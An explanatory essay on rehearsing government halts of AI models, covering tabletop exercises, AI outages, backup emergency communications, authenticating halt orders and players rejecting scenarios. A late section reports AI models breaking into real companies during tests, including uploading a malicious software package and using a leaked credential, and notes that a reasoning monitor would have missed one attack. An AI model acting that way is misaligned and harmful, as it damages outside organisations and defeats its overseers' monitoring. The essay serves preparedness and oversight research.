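Companies and public services that use AI need to practise working without it. The Global Resilience Federation, an American non-profit that helps industries share information about threats, held an exercise called AI Interrupted on 2 April 2026. Holland & Knight's *AI Interrupted* (2026) describes it as a three-hour online event that one of the law firm's attorneys helped lead. Panellists were to work through an AI-driven disruption and help participants find out where their businesses depended on AI.

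The Global Resilience Federation scheduled another session for 24 June. Its *AI Interrupted* (2026) announcement says participants would test their "Minimum Viable Service Levels", meaning the least an organisation can provide without causing unacceptable harm.

Suppose an insurance company receives 2,000 claims each working day and uses AI to process most of them. If the AI stops, staff can process 600 a day by hand. That is enough to meet the minimum the company has set, which is to settle the 500 most urgent claims on the day they arrive. But the backlog grows by 1,400 claims a day and reaches 14,000 after ten working days. When the AI returns, the company can process 2,500 claims a day, which leaves only 500 a day to reduce the backlog, so clearing it takes another 28 working days. Some customers wait for weeks even though the company meets its minimum throughout. A three-hour exercise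 could show whether the company had set a minimum, but participants could easily miss the backlog.

No findings from either session appear to be public, so it is unclear how many participants had set minimum levels or could meet them. The announcements do not mention a government order to stop a model. Whether a government ordered the halt may not matter much at first to the organisations that lose the AI, because they have to switch to their backup arrangements either way. It matters more later, when they want to know how long the halt will last and whether they may use another model.

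*CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* describes an exercise held by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. Emergency-call and public safety officials discussed how AI could make threats to their work worse. To prepare for a halt, these officials would also need to know which of their own tools would stop working.

### What real outages show

Accidental failures of AI services also provide some evidence about dependence on them. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, which tracks disruptions using reports from the public, listed 22 ChatGPT incidents in the year to early September 2026. They lasted about an hour on average and 22.5 hours in total, an uptime of about 99.7%. The total is roughly 25 times the 53 minutes of downtime a year typical of the systems that control the American power grid.

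Other services have also had frequent problems. The AI Downside's *Claude Keeps Going Down, and Anthropic's Own Status Page Says So* (2026), a post on a blog critical of AI, counted about 20 incidents in the first 24 days of August on the status page of Anthropic, Claude's developer. Many were partial failures, in which Claude was slow or returned more errors than usual.

Keeping an account with a second AI company doesn't always protect users from an outage. Chowdhury (2026), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT down, millions locked out from the AI chatbot*, reported that Claude, Gemini and Grok also had disruptions when ChatGPT failed on 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether this was a coincidence or whether users leaving ChatGPT overloaded its competitors. Such overloading would be a serious problem in a halt, since customers of the halted model would all need a replacement at once.

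Competing services can also share a supplier. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude. A business that used Claude as its backup for ChatGPT could have lost both.

The failure of one small component can stop most of a company's AI service. *OpenAI's 3.5-Hour Outage Failed 75% of ChatGPT Requests* (Faisal, 2026) draws on OpenAI's own account of a failure on 21 November 2026. Engineers were doing routine maintenance on a database that OpenAI uses to check who is logging in when both copies that answer these checks failed together. The outage lasted 211 minutes, and at its worst, 75% of requests failed across ChatGPT and the service that other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products.

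A halt that used the same weak point, by switching off the login system, would lock out customers quickly. But it would not necessarily stop the models, which could keep running on OpenAI's machines for its own staff. It would also cut customers off from every model, including those the authorities considered safe.

The public accounts of these outages describe what broke in much more detail than what customers lost. Most of the outages were also short enough for people to wait, as a lawyer can when a document summary is delayed by an hour. In a three-week halt the lawyer couldn't wait, and a hospital might have no staff left who remembered the old procedure. Outages are therefore better evidence of how often organisations need a backup than of whether the backup would last through a long halt.

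### Proposals for losing control

These exercises are part of a wider effort to prepare for loss of control, in which people can no longer adequately restrain an autonomous AI system. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) proposed borrowing methods from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also have to prepare for threats whose timing and exact form are unknown. Loss of control was one of its three scenarios for the US government.

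RAND's most detailed proposal is *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025), which follows an incident from detection to escalation and containment.

Detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on what loss of control means and what would count as evidence of it. They also want governments to track large computing resources, which would help officials find the machines they need to halt.

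They found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and that governments consider making incident reporting compulsory. They also call for protected channels through which employees could warn the government, which would be valuable if a company's managers were slow to admit a problem.

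Containment measures should be fast and flexible, but Somani and colleagues warn that they may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. Ordinary cyber defences, such as firewalls, may not be enough.

RAND's European exercises showed the same lack of thresholds a year later. This supports the recommendation, but the two studies are not entirely independent because Henri van Soest and Sana Zakaria worked on both. The officials' struggle to agree is more persuasive evidence, because they were independent of RAND.

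*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) suggests limiting beforehand where an AI system is deployed, what it can access and what it has permission to do. For example, a hospital could let an AI agent monitor its medicine stocks but give it no access to patient records, and require a pharmacist to approve each order. If the agent began to behave strangely, the hospital could first withdraw its permission to prepare orders, then disconnect it from the stock system, and switch it off only if those steps failed. A halt exercise could include partial measures like these, which cause less disruption than a full shutdown. They would be much less useful against a model that had already found a way around its limits.

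### Later exercises and plans in 2026

AI companies are holding exercises of their own. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are planning for the political reaction to a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's teams discuss a range of possible scenarios, while Anthropic declined to comment. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, so it probably gives the companies little practice at stopping a model.

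In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) criticises this planning as a repeat of 30 years of warnings about cyber doom. He objects that it treats catastrophe as inevitable and assumes the public will panic, and that journalists then take the planning as evidence of the danger. He is right that an invented scenario is not evidence that the event will happen. But a company can sensibly rehearse an unlikely emergency, just as an office holds fire drills without expecting a fire. The criticism is stronger when companies use such scenarios to influence legislation.

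On 27 April 2026, the US Army brought 14 senior cyber security executives to the Pentagon for a half-day tabletop exercise. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies. Several of these companies would be essential to an AI halt, but the exercise was meant to help the Army adopt AI agents for defence more quickly.

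Britain is at an earlier stage. On 12 October, the AI minister told Parliament that the government was developing plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that such an incident could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. The government is also looking at how organisations could report near misses, which would give exercise planners realistic material. Neither document announces an exercise.

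Four days later, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 countries intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks in finance. Officials had not set a date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The G7 had already simulated a large cyberattack across its members' financial systems on 18 May.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public account of a government exercise whose main purpose was to rehearse halting AI models. None of the exercises below appears to have taken players from the decision to stop a model through to its restart.

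| Exercise | AI developers | Cloud companies | Dependent services | Halt decision | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, 2025 | None listed | None listed | None listed | Players discussed isolating data centres and shutting down infected machines | Players discussed backups for infrastructure, but no AI restart |
| CISA tabletops, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the second | None reported | None reported |
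| Institute for Security and Technology, 2025 | None listed | None listed | None listed | Players discussed containment; no decision reported | None reported |
| AI Interrupted, 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, the intended participants | None reported | None reported |
| European tabletops, published 2026 | No, officials only | No, officials only | No, officials only | Players discussed restricting access to the model | None reported |
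| US Army tabletop, 2026 | Yes | Yes | None listed | None reported | None reported |

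## Emergency communications when ordinary networks fail

Some of RAND's players doubted that they could trust ordinary phone networks, and the power industry has run into versions of this problem since 2013. Crisis plans rely on phone calls, email and conference calls, but the crisis may have knocked out all three. The usual remedy is out-of-band communications, which are channels, such as satellite phones or radio, that do not depend on the networks being attacked or shut down.

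### One finding over twelve years

Phones and email kept working throughout GridEx II in November 2013, and the organisers emailed the exercise's scripted events to players. Even so, players noticed that some important channels had no backup, according to NERC's *Grid Security Exercise GridEx II After-Action Report* (2014). Some control-room operators practised with phones that did not run over the internet. Technical faults and limited capacity also kept people out of the industry-wide conference calls.

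At GridEx IV in 2017, the organisers simulated a communications blackout around Washington, which interrupted the E-ISAC's broadcast call to participants. SHARES, a federal programme for sharing high-frequency radio, then sent a brief message on the E-ISAC's behalf to prompt utilities to use their backups. NERC's *Grid Security Exercise GridEx IV Lessons Learned* (2018) reports that many organisations found that employees did not know about the backups or were unfamiliar with them, and that some backups were inadequate. NERC still marked its objective of improving communication as achieved. In its survey, 99% of respondents said they had exercised internal communications well or very well, but only 72% said the same of communications with neighbouring organisations and their reliability coordinator.

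In the much harsher scenario of GridEx VI in 2021, executives lost landline and mobile service over a wide area. Utility Dive reported that they agreed the outage would practically stop engineers from restoring the grid. Phone networks need electricity once their batteries and generators run out, and engineers need phones to coordinate each step of the restoration. NERC called for simple, highly reliable alternatives and warned that providing them was "not a trivial initiative".

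The executive tabletop at GridEx VII in 2023 exposed two more specific gaps. NERC runs a hotline for the reliability coordinators of the United States and Canada, and the scenario knocked out its main site. A second phone line through the same building would not have helped much. Industry leaders also had no shared directory of satellite phone numbers, so an executive with a satellite phone could be reached only by people who already had the number.

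NERC said it would improve the hotline's backup. The recommendation on satellite phones was weaker, according to Daily Energy Insider. It called for the E-ISAC to evaluate the platforms, processes and costs of a directory for the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, a group of chief executives that works with the government. The E-ISAC could do that without producing a directory. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that the directory exists or that the hotline has its new backup.

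| Exercise | Report | Finding on communications | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridEx II | March 2014 | Some channels had no backup, and conference calls lacked capacity | Simulated blackout at GridEx IV |
| GridEx IV | March 2018 | Staff did not know about their backups or were unfamiliar with them | NERC urged utilities to adopt priority calling and the E-ISAC to get its own radio; the results are not clear publicly |
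| GridEx VI | 2022 | Losing landlines and mobiles would practically stop restoration | Officials planned to work on alternatives before the next GridEx |
| GridEx VII | 2024 | Hotline depended on its main site; no shared satellite phone directory | NERC promised a better hotline backup and a study of a directory; no public confirmation of either |
| Cyber Storm IX | September 2024 | No headline finding on lost phones or internet | None reported |
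| Quantum Dawn VIII | After November 2025 | Many firms had not tested the loss of a transatlantic cable | None reported |
| GridEx VIII | March 2026 | Scenario included telecommunications failures; public coverage of the findings concentrates on drones | Energy Department communications drill in September 2026 |

CISA's report on Cyber Storm IX does not discuss emergency communications. This is only weak evidence that players could have coped, because the cloud attack did not force anyone to manage without a phone. Players in the 2018 SIMEX coordinated by conference call, so they did not find out what they would do without one either.

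Real communications failures also still occur without an attacker. In June 2026, NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced a lesson for the industry titled "Loss of Telecommunications due to Lack of Contractor Oversight".

### How the backups work and fail

Emergency planners often rank their channels as primary, alternate, contingency and emergency, or PACE. In the MITRE paper *Building PACE Capabilities for the Current Threat Environment*, Sledjeski and Bristow (2025) warn that these layers are often less separate than they look. As with banks' transatlantic connections, a second phone company may use the same cable as the first, so it can be a reasonable alternate but a poor emergency channel. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, 74% of mobile sites in western North Carolina were down. The state's backup radio network also had trouble, partly because debris kept crews from refuelling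 the generators at its towers.

Priority calling helps important callers get through when a public network is crowded. In the United States, a user of the Government Emergency Telecommunications Service dials an access number and enters a PIN, and the call goes ahead of ordinary ones when a line becomes free. A companion service covers mobile phones. Priority calling is very useful after an earthquake, when the network may be intact but too many people are calling at once. It adds no capacity, and it doesn't help where a phone mast has lost power or an attacker has disabled a carrier's equipment. Users need little practice, but they have to enrol beforehand and remember the procedure.

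A satellite phone works without local masts, but it needs a charged battery and usually a clear view of the sky. Most calls pass through a ground station and then over land networks. Capacity is limited, and in a widespread failure many organisations would switch to satellites at once. Staff who have never used the handset may struggle to make a call, or may leave it switched off indoors.

Satellite internet can carry far more, including video calls, but a single failure can disconnect many customers at once. In 2022, hackers disrupted Viasat's KA-SAT network, cutting off many Ukrainians and interfering with the remote control of more than 5,000 German wind turbines, according to README's *Dire grid hacking scenario sparked “shields up” approach to Russian threat*. In July 2025, a software failure took Starlink offline around the world for about two and a half hours. Satellite operators also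 increasingly rely on cloud computing, so an AI halt that closed whole data centres, instead of stopping particular models, could cut off this backup too.

High-frequency radio depends least on other people's networks. Its signals bounce off the upper atmosphere, so stations 3,000 miles apart can communicate with only radios, antennas and electricity. The best frequency changes with the time of day and the sun's activity, so operators need regular practice. Sledjeski and Bristow give the capacity as 3 to 240 kilobits per second. At the lowest speed, a written order of 2,000 characters would take about five seconds to send, but a 10-megabyte file would take more than seven hours, even without errors. The radio is therefore good for orders and short reports but nearly useless for sharing technical evidence about a model.

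A separate messaging service is most useful when attackers may be reading a company's email, because responders can move their discussion there unnoticed. Capacity is rarely a problem, and people already know how to send a message. But the service still needs the internet, and it may share a cloud provider with the affected systems. Signal, a popular encrypted messaging app, stopped working for many people during an Amazon Web Services outage in October 2025. Organisers also need to practise adding and removing members. In 2023, a wrong setting opened the intelligence section of a Department of Homeland Security information-sharing network to all its users for about two months.

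One infrastructure operator told Sledjeski and Bristow, "we would use runners". Sledjeski and Bristow think this could work in a small area with trained people and known relay points, but not at large scale without many staff. If a courier can visit eight sites a day, reaching 100 sites in one day takes 13 couriers, and each reply needs another journey. Couriers also need fuel and open roads. They may be more useful before a crisis, delivering printed contact lists and security codes.

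Printed contact lists are often out of date. Sledjeski and Bristow drew on a classified tabletop exercise in 2024 with more than 200 participants from 70 organisations. Many utilities and emergency managers were unsure whether their printed lists were complete, and some no longer kept any. Most participants said their organisations rarely practised their backup plans. The paper recommends weekly drills for every shift, in which staff check a partner's contact details and call them on an emergency channel. It also suggests rules for sites that lose contact. For example, a site that has heard nothing from the control centre for a set number of hours could send someone there for instructions.

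### Reaching 100 organisations by voice

Suppose one coordinator has to read an emergency order to 100 organisations by phone. Each call takes four minutes, including time for the recipient to repeat the order back. If everyone answers, the calls take 6 hours and 40 minutes. If three in ten attempts fail and each failure wastes a minute, the job takes about 43 minutes longer.

With a call tree, the coordinator could call ten lead organisations, each of which would then call nine others. The coordinator would finish after 40 minutes, and the last lead would need another 36 to make its calls. The order would spread faster still if everyone who heard it kept calling others, because the number of people who knew would double every four minutes.

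| Method | Time until the last organisation hears | Chance of reaching an organisation at the end of the longest chain, if each call has a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator calls all 100 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 95% |
| Coordinator calls 10 leads, who each call 9 others | 1 hour 16 minutes | 90% |
| Everyone who has heard keeps calling others | 28 minutes | 70% |

The fastest method is also the easiest to break, because one missed call can leave a whole branch uninformed. People could also garble the order at up to seven steps. Asking each lead to report back would reveal most of the gaps but require another ten calls. A conference call would avoid the problem if it had enough capacity and the network still worked.

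In an AI halt, the order of the calls would matter more than the total time they take. If five companies run the dangerous model, the coordinator can reach all of them in 20 minutes by calling them first. Hospitals and banks that use the model should be told soon afterwards, ideally by someone else, so that their questions do not delay the calls to those companies.

### Knowing that an order is genuine

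A recipient also has to know that the caller is who they claim to be. In 2025, an impostor used AI to imitate the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, with voice and text messages on Signal. The app's encryption protected the messages from eavesdroppers but did not prove who had sent them. In an AI halt, a rival or a hostile state could forge an order to shut down a healthy service, or someone could forge a cancellation to keep a dangerous model running.

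The simplest defence against a faked call is to hang up and call a number printed in the emergency plan. This defeats a cloned voice or a fake caller ID, but not an attacker who controls the phone network. Calling back also creates a queue. If 100 organisations each call back for two minutes, they occupy one line for 3 hours and 20 minutes, or ten lines for 20 minutes.

Printed codes can verify a caller over any voice channel, including radio. Each company keeps a unique sheet of numbered codes, and the government office keeps a copy. When the office calls with an order, the company picks a line, say 37, and asks for the six-digit code printed there. An impostor has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it. Both sides then cross off line 37, so a recording of the call is useless later. The office must give out codes only in calls it has placed itself. Otherwise, an impostor whom the company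 asks for line 37 could phone the office, pose as the company and get the code.

A digital signature is better for written orders. The sender's computer uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the text, and the recipient's computer checks it with a matching public key installed beforehand. If anyone changes a word, the check fails. One common type is only 64 bytes long, so even a slow radio link can carry it in well under a second. The order also needs a serial number and an expiry time, or someone could resend an old one. If someone steals the secret key, the government needs another trusted way to tell everyone to stop accepting signatures made with it.

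Sledjeski and Bristow suggest codebooks, which let people talk on an open channel without revealing sensitive information. However, a codebook does not prove the sender's identity, since anyone who stole it could compose a convincing message.

Even perfect authentication would not catch a mistake by an authorized sender. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false missile alert through the official system, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. A halt plan therefore needs an equally secure way to cancel an order. It could also specify what companies should do while they verify an order. For example, they could prevent anyone from copying the model to new machines, which would cause little disruption if the order proved false.

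Executives at GridEx IV suggested using template emergency orders in a later exercise. Templates would help recipients notice a missing signature or serial number. Planners could then send one genuine order and one forgery during the exercise and count how many companies obeyed each.

### Why the problem keeps coming back

Cost explains part of the recurrence, though it can hardly explain an out-of-date phone list, which a company can fix in an afternoon. Manny Cancel, then head of the E-ISAC, said of the GridEx VII recommendations that they "require resources, they require funding". One of the most expensive was extra infrastructure to carry voice and data between control centres. The Electricity Advisory Committee's *Resilient Communication for Grid Security* (2025), a report advising the Energy Department, favours private networks that utilities own, but acknowledges that they cost more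 than commercial ones. An industry representative quoted by the National Academies argued that such networks are more reliable and better hardened against damage. The committee says utilities would find it very hard to outbid phone companies for the radio frequencies they want.

Unclear ownership better explains the gaps between organisations. After GridEx VI, Brandon Wales, then CISA's executive director, said backups existed but questions remained about what the government should provide and what companies should handle themselves. Four years earlier, NERC's report had asked industry and government leaders to assign an owner to each recommendation and report on progress. A utility can buy its own satellite phones but cannot by itself maintain a directory for the whole industry. The GridEx IV survey fits this explanation, because people rated their practice with outsiders much lower than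 their practice with colleagues.

The scenarios also became harsher, so the repeated finding does not describe quite the same weakness each time. Players in 2013 noticed missing backups while their phones still worked, and ten years later executives were discussing the loss of a specialised hotline. Some utilities could have improved a great deal in between and still failed the harder test. Harsher scenarios explain the growing demands on infrastructure, but not why some staff do not know what equipment they have. NERC reported that problem in 2018, and MITRE's participants still admitted to too little practice in 2024.

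That looks like a failure to learn, although the evidence is incomplete because different people took part and nobody has published repeated measurements of the same organisations. The industry has at least begun to practise more. *Connected Under Pressure* (2026), from the Energy Department's emergency office, CESER, invited energy companies to a September 2026 communications drill based partly on lessons from GridEx. In about 15 minutes, each organisation was to contact at least two others over its backup systems.

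The participants agreed on the time beforehand, so the drill could show that the equipment worked but not that anyone would answer an unexpected call at night. There appear to be no public results yet. The department could learn much more by repeating the drill without warning and recording why any calls failed. Missing equipment would suggest a cost problem, a missing number for another organisation would suggest unclear responsibility, and a working satellite phone that nobody knew how to use would suggest a lack of practice.

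## When players reject the scenario

Scenario denial, which exercise designers also call "fighting the scenario", occurs when players refuse to accept an exercise's premises and argue with the script instead of responding to it. A scenario in which an AI model becomes dangerous is much easier to dispute than a communications drill, where a satellite phone either connects or doesn't.

Denial can take several forms. Suppose hospital managers in an exercise learn that the government has halted the AI model behind their scheduling software for three weeks. One manager says no government would ever do this. Another says the supplier's contract guarantees a replacement model, so the software would keep working. A third accepts the news but spends the next hour drafting a press statement, which she has done many times before, while nobody decides which appointments to cancel. Organisers can easily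 miss this last form, working on an easier problem, because the player is busy and has not objected to anything.

*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a guide to how military wargames fail, offers some explanations. A game depends on players agreeing to accept its limits, and "spoil-sport" players refuse to acknowledge the game at all. More often, players disengage because they are bored, feel that their choices make no difference, or distrust a computer model they don't understand. When a game contradicts what players already believe, their resistance is often a sign of poor communication with the organisers. Players in roles above their experience also tend to make the kinds of decisions they know from their own jobs, which would explain the press statement.

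Evidence on how often players reject a scenario is mostly anecdotal. Weuve and colleagues started from designers' memories of games that had gone wrong, and organisers seldom publish who objected to what. For example, The Cipher Brief's *How to Run a Cyber War…Game*, written by an organiser, omits individual reactions because the sessions were off the record. Consultants have a standard reply to "this would never happen", which suggests they hear it fairly often. There appears to be no detailed first-hand account of players rejecting a pandemic scenario.

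### Solving a more familiar problem

Joe Weiss, a control-systems engineer, took part in a US Naval War College game in July 2019 and described it in *The gap between war games and reality* (Control Global, 2019). In his account, players representing four large utilities found malicious software in the networks that run their equipment and assumed that the hostile Red State had planted it to attack the grid. The malware actually came from somewhere else, and the organisers had included it as a distraction.

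The malware had caused no outages and damaged no equipment. The utilities nevertheless cut all their connections to outside companies, including those for payroll and the energy market, and the players representing the Department of Defense took offensive action against Red State. Some utilities later reconnected their office and control networks as though nothing had happened. Weiss thought this behaviour was very different from what utilities had done when they found real malware, such as the BlackEnergy2 program that reached American grid networks in about 2014.

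Few engineers or operations staff took part, and Weiss thought such staff could have explained what the malware put at risk and how disconnecting would affect the grid. Weiss was only one participant, and he has long argued that the industry neglects control-system engineering. But the players had plainly accepted the scenario. They focused on the familiar question of how to respond to an enemy attack and gave too little attention to whether the malware was dangerous.

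Telling players to believe the script would not have prevented this and might have made it worse, because people who expect an attack are quick to see one. Players invited to rehearse an AI halt could similarly order one on evidence that would never persuade them outside the exercise.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Organisers can also reject a player's moves. The US military's Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million exercise, was meant to test a new approach to war called rapid decisive operations. Paul Van Riper, a Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing Red forces, which defeated a simulated American naval group in ten minutes, partly by launching attacks from commercial ships, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

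Van Riper described what happened next in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon declassified in part in 2024. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience judged that the American losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. The control group worked backwards from the number of ships the American side needed to continue and ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them major warships or amphibious ships.

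From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave instructions to his chief of staff. Controllers told Red which air-defence radars to switch on so that American forces could destroy them, and planned to turn off any that survived. When the Americans could not gather enough strength to attack four defended islands, the controllers had Red surrender two. American forces failed to find Red's commander, so the controllers scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

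The organisers had practical reasons for some of this. The simulation had to keep pace with real forces in live events, and there were too few staff for full play at night. Restoring a sunken fleet can be sensible if thousands of people still need to practise, but the later results are then very weak evidence of whether the new approach would defeat an enemy who is free to respond. Weuve and colleagues' list of ways wargames go wrong includes undocumented rulings by controllers and the claim that a game "validated the concept".

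Van Riper had an interest in defending his own performance, but his report reproduces the control group's messages, which makes the scripting hard to dispute. It also describes how the organisers failed to imagine the ways Red might communicate. Red expected the Americans to intercept its calls, so it used couriers for its most sensitive messages and flashing lights to direct aircraft. The controllers assumed that Red would turn to mobile and satellite phones once it lost its main network, and changed their minds only after detailed briefings.

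Directing the opposing force is much less of a problem when everyone knows about it and the aim is training. At Cyber Guard 2016, the training director told Military Times that the opposing force "works for me". C4ISRNET (2017) reported that assessors at another American exercise, Cyber Flag, could use injects to force a team to take a particular action. One team leader there said the situations felt like ones he might really face.

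Players need more freedom in a test of an AI halt. If a player found a way to keep the model running despite the halt and the controllers disallowed it, the exercise would hide the weakness it was meant to find. The controllers could instead record that the evasion had worked, then declare the model stopped so that everyone else could practise the next stage.

### Checking an objection without stopping play

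Some objections are attempts to avoid a hard decision. *Who Needs to be at the Table*, a guide to tabletop exercises from the consultancy NRI, makes suspending disbelief a ground rule. If players say the event would never happen, the guide advises the facilitator to ask what their role would require if it were happening now. This is a good way to get a reluctant executive to decide, but it can also silence a player who knows that the script is wrong.

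Exercise scripts are often wrong. *Cyber Security Exercises and Reality* (2017) argues that exercises hand players tidy, artificial evidence, although collecting evidence is one of the hardest parts of a real investigation. It also criticises simplifying threats until managers and politicians can understand them. A forensic investigator who raised these points during play would be giving the organisers useful information. Players may also stray from the plan because the organisers explained the rules badly. In *Build a Smart Exercise and Respond to the Unexpected*, Riecker (2020) tells organisers to consider this possibility before blaming the players.

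Organisers can keep an exercise going while they check whether a player's objection is right. Suppose a cloud engineer says that a model could not have attacked anyone because its test environment has no internet connection. The facilitator asks which safeguard would have blocked the connection, writes down the answer and asks the engineer to continue as though that safeguard had failed. Meanwhile, specialists in the control cell check the claim, ideally with someone from outside the engineer's company.

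If the engineer is right and the scenario depends on that connection, the controllers should find another plausible route or discount the findings that rely on the connection. If the engineer is wrong, the exercise has exposed misplaced confidence in a safeguard, which belongs in the after-action report. The company can test the control afterwards if the specialists can't settle the matter that day.

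An expert can usually say what evidence would settle the question, while someone avoiding a decision may raise a new objection as soon as the specialists have answered the last one. But a script with many faults can also prompt repeated objections, so the organiser should rely more on the specialists' check than on how the player behaves.

Millennium Challenge gives a good example of such a check. After the attack on the fleet, staff discovered that the simulation had not allowed some American missiles to shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, an error that favoured Red. When the naval expert removed every hit by an air-launched missile and reassessed the losses, the Americans had lost just one ship fewer.

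### Making a scenario easier to accept

The most direct remedy is to let people who run the systems help write the scenario. They can correct technical mistakes beforehand, and their colleagues may trust a scenario they have approved. *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (Cabinet Office, 2024) also recommends peer review of scenarios. However, people who help write the scenario know what is coming and cannot play normally, so a small company may lose its best responder for the exercise. They may also steer the scenario away from weaknesses that would embarrass them.

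Fictional countries, such as Crimsonia in GridEx VIII, let players respond to an attack without first arguing about a real government's intentions. A fictional AI company would also help, because a real developer might refuse to join an exercise in which its own product caused the emergency. But players could not then use what they know about the real developer or find out whether its contracts allow a halt.

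Players find it much harder to call a scenario impossible when it is based on a real incident. But they may know how the incident ended, and those who have studied it will look for the same warning signs. Planners can change the target and the timing, though each change gives sceptical players something new to question.

Organisers can also state their assumptions. The State of Oregon's *Facilitator Handbook*, a template for tabletop exercises, has a section for "Exercise Assumptions and Artificialities". In an AI exercise, organisers might tell players that a monitoring system has failed and that they should not spend time on the cause. This avoids arguments, but the exercise then cannot test whether the monitoring would have worked. A long list of assumptions may also give players more to dispute.

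Working backwards suits players who trust their safeguards too much. The organiser says that the failure has happened and asks what must have gone wrong. An engineer who was certain that an attack would fail may then remember that the filter is switched off during maintenance. Smith and colleagues used a version of this in some of RAND's exercises, asking players what anyone could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or reduce the harm. Working backwards leaves less time to practise the response, and people can build a convincing path to almost any disaster, so a plausible explanation is not evidence that the disaster is likely.

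### AI scenarios after the 2026 intrusions

Smith and colleagues do not report any of RAND's players rejecting the premise of a rogue AI. The scenario was set only 12 to 18 months ahead, and players were to assume that technology and world politics had changed little except as described in the script. An expert briefed them in each turn and answered questions. Players debated who was responsible, but the script had left that open, so they were not rejecting the scenario.

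This is weak evidence that officials in general would accept such a scenario. RAND chose many participants because they worked on AI or were interested in it. Its notetakers focused on the issues, capabilities and plans that players raised, so they may not have recorded a passing complaint that the scenario was far-fetched.

The think tank ISIS Malaysia (2026) wrote in a March report on a tabletop exercise that depictions of rogue AI as killer robots or all-knowing computers "aren't anchored on reality". It argued that regulation, competition and uneven adoption might prevent any one AI from dominating civilian life. This is a reasonable objection to a scenario about an all-powerful machine, but it does not rule out a single model breaking into a company.

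Four months later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had done so. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude entered real organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth, among runs that its first scan had missed. A much wider search afterwards found no others as serious, and Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September 2026. In all four incidents, the model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

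In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password or similar credential, which the model used to enter a security company's database. It kept saying that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer clues, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was allowed, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target.

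If a player says that safeguards would have stopped the model, the organiser can cite these incidents and ask which safeguard would have worked and whether it would have been switched on. The tests were deliberately run without the usual protections against cyberattacks, and Anthropic found that those protections would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it would have wrongly concluded from that reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

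The scenario could also plausibly start with deliberate internet access rather than a mistaken connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

Some observers remained sceptical about what the intrusions meant. In *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Constellation Research asked whether they were a "real worry or marketing" and noted that the models had attacked only after prompting. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, drew the same lesson as he had from an earlier OpenAI incident, which he considered mainly a failure of containment. For a scenario writer, both points support a story about a badly isolated test much better than one about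 a model that decides by itself to attack the world.

| Premise | Support from Anthropic's four incidents | What remains speculative |
|---|---|---|
| A model attacks outside organisations | It happened in all four | The same behaviour in ordinary use, which Anthropic considers unlikely |
| The developer finds out late | Anthropic found a January incident in August | A similar delay while the model is causing obvious, widespread damage |
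| Monitoring fails | One type of monitor would have missed the worst incident | Every safeguard failing together |
| Many AI agents work together | None; each run involved one model working alone | Coordinated agents spreading around the world |
| A model resists a halt | None; one model stopped once it realised its target was real | A model hiding from its operators or fighting a shutdown |

The incidents therefore support the opening of a scenario like Robot Insurgency much better than its second turn, in which agents spread worldwide and take over factories. The later events may still be possible. Anthropic's own tests had not shown that its models would behave this badly, so the lack of coordination in four incidents is limited reassurance.

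An organiser could begin with a documented intrusion and add one speculative premise at a time, noting which one players first object to. If cloud engineers accept that a model has broken into a customer's network but say it could not copy itself to another data centre, specialists can check that claim. Building the scenario gradually would take longer than announcing a worldwide emergency at the start, and the players might run out of time before they had to order a halt.

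## What the published reports reveal and whether exercises improve readiness

Outsiders know only what an exercise's organisers and players choose to publish. After GridEx VII, the public learned that industry leaders had no shared directory of satellite phone numbers, but not which utilities had struggled. Some of this secrecy is sensible, but it makes it hard to tell whether an exercise left anyone better prepared, and therefore how useful a rehearsal of an AI halt would be.

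### How organisers restrict findings

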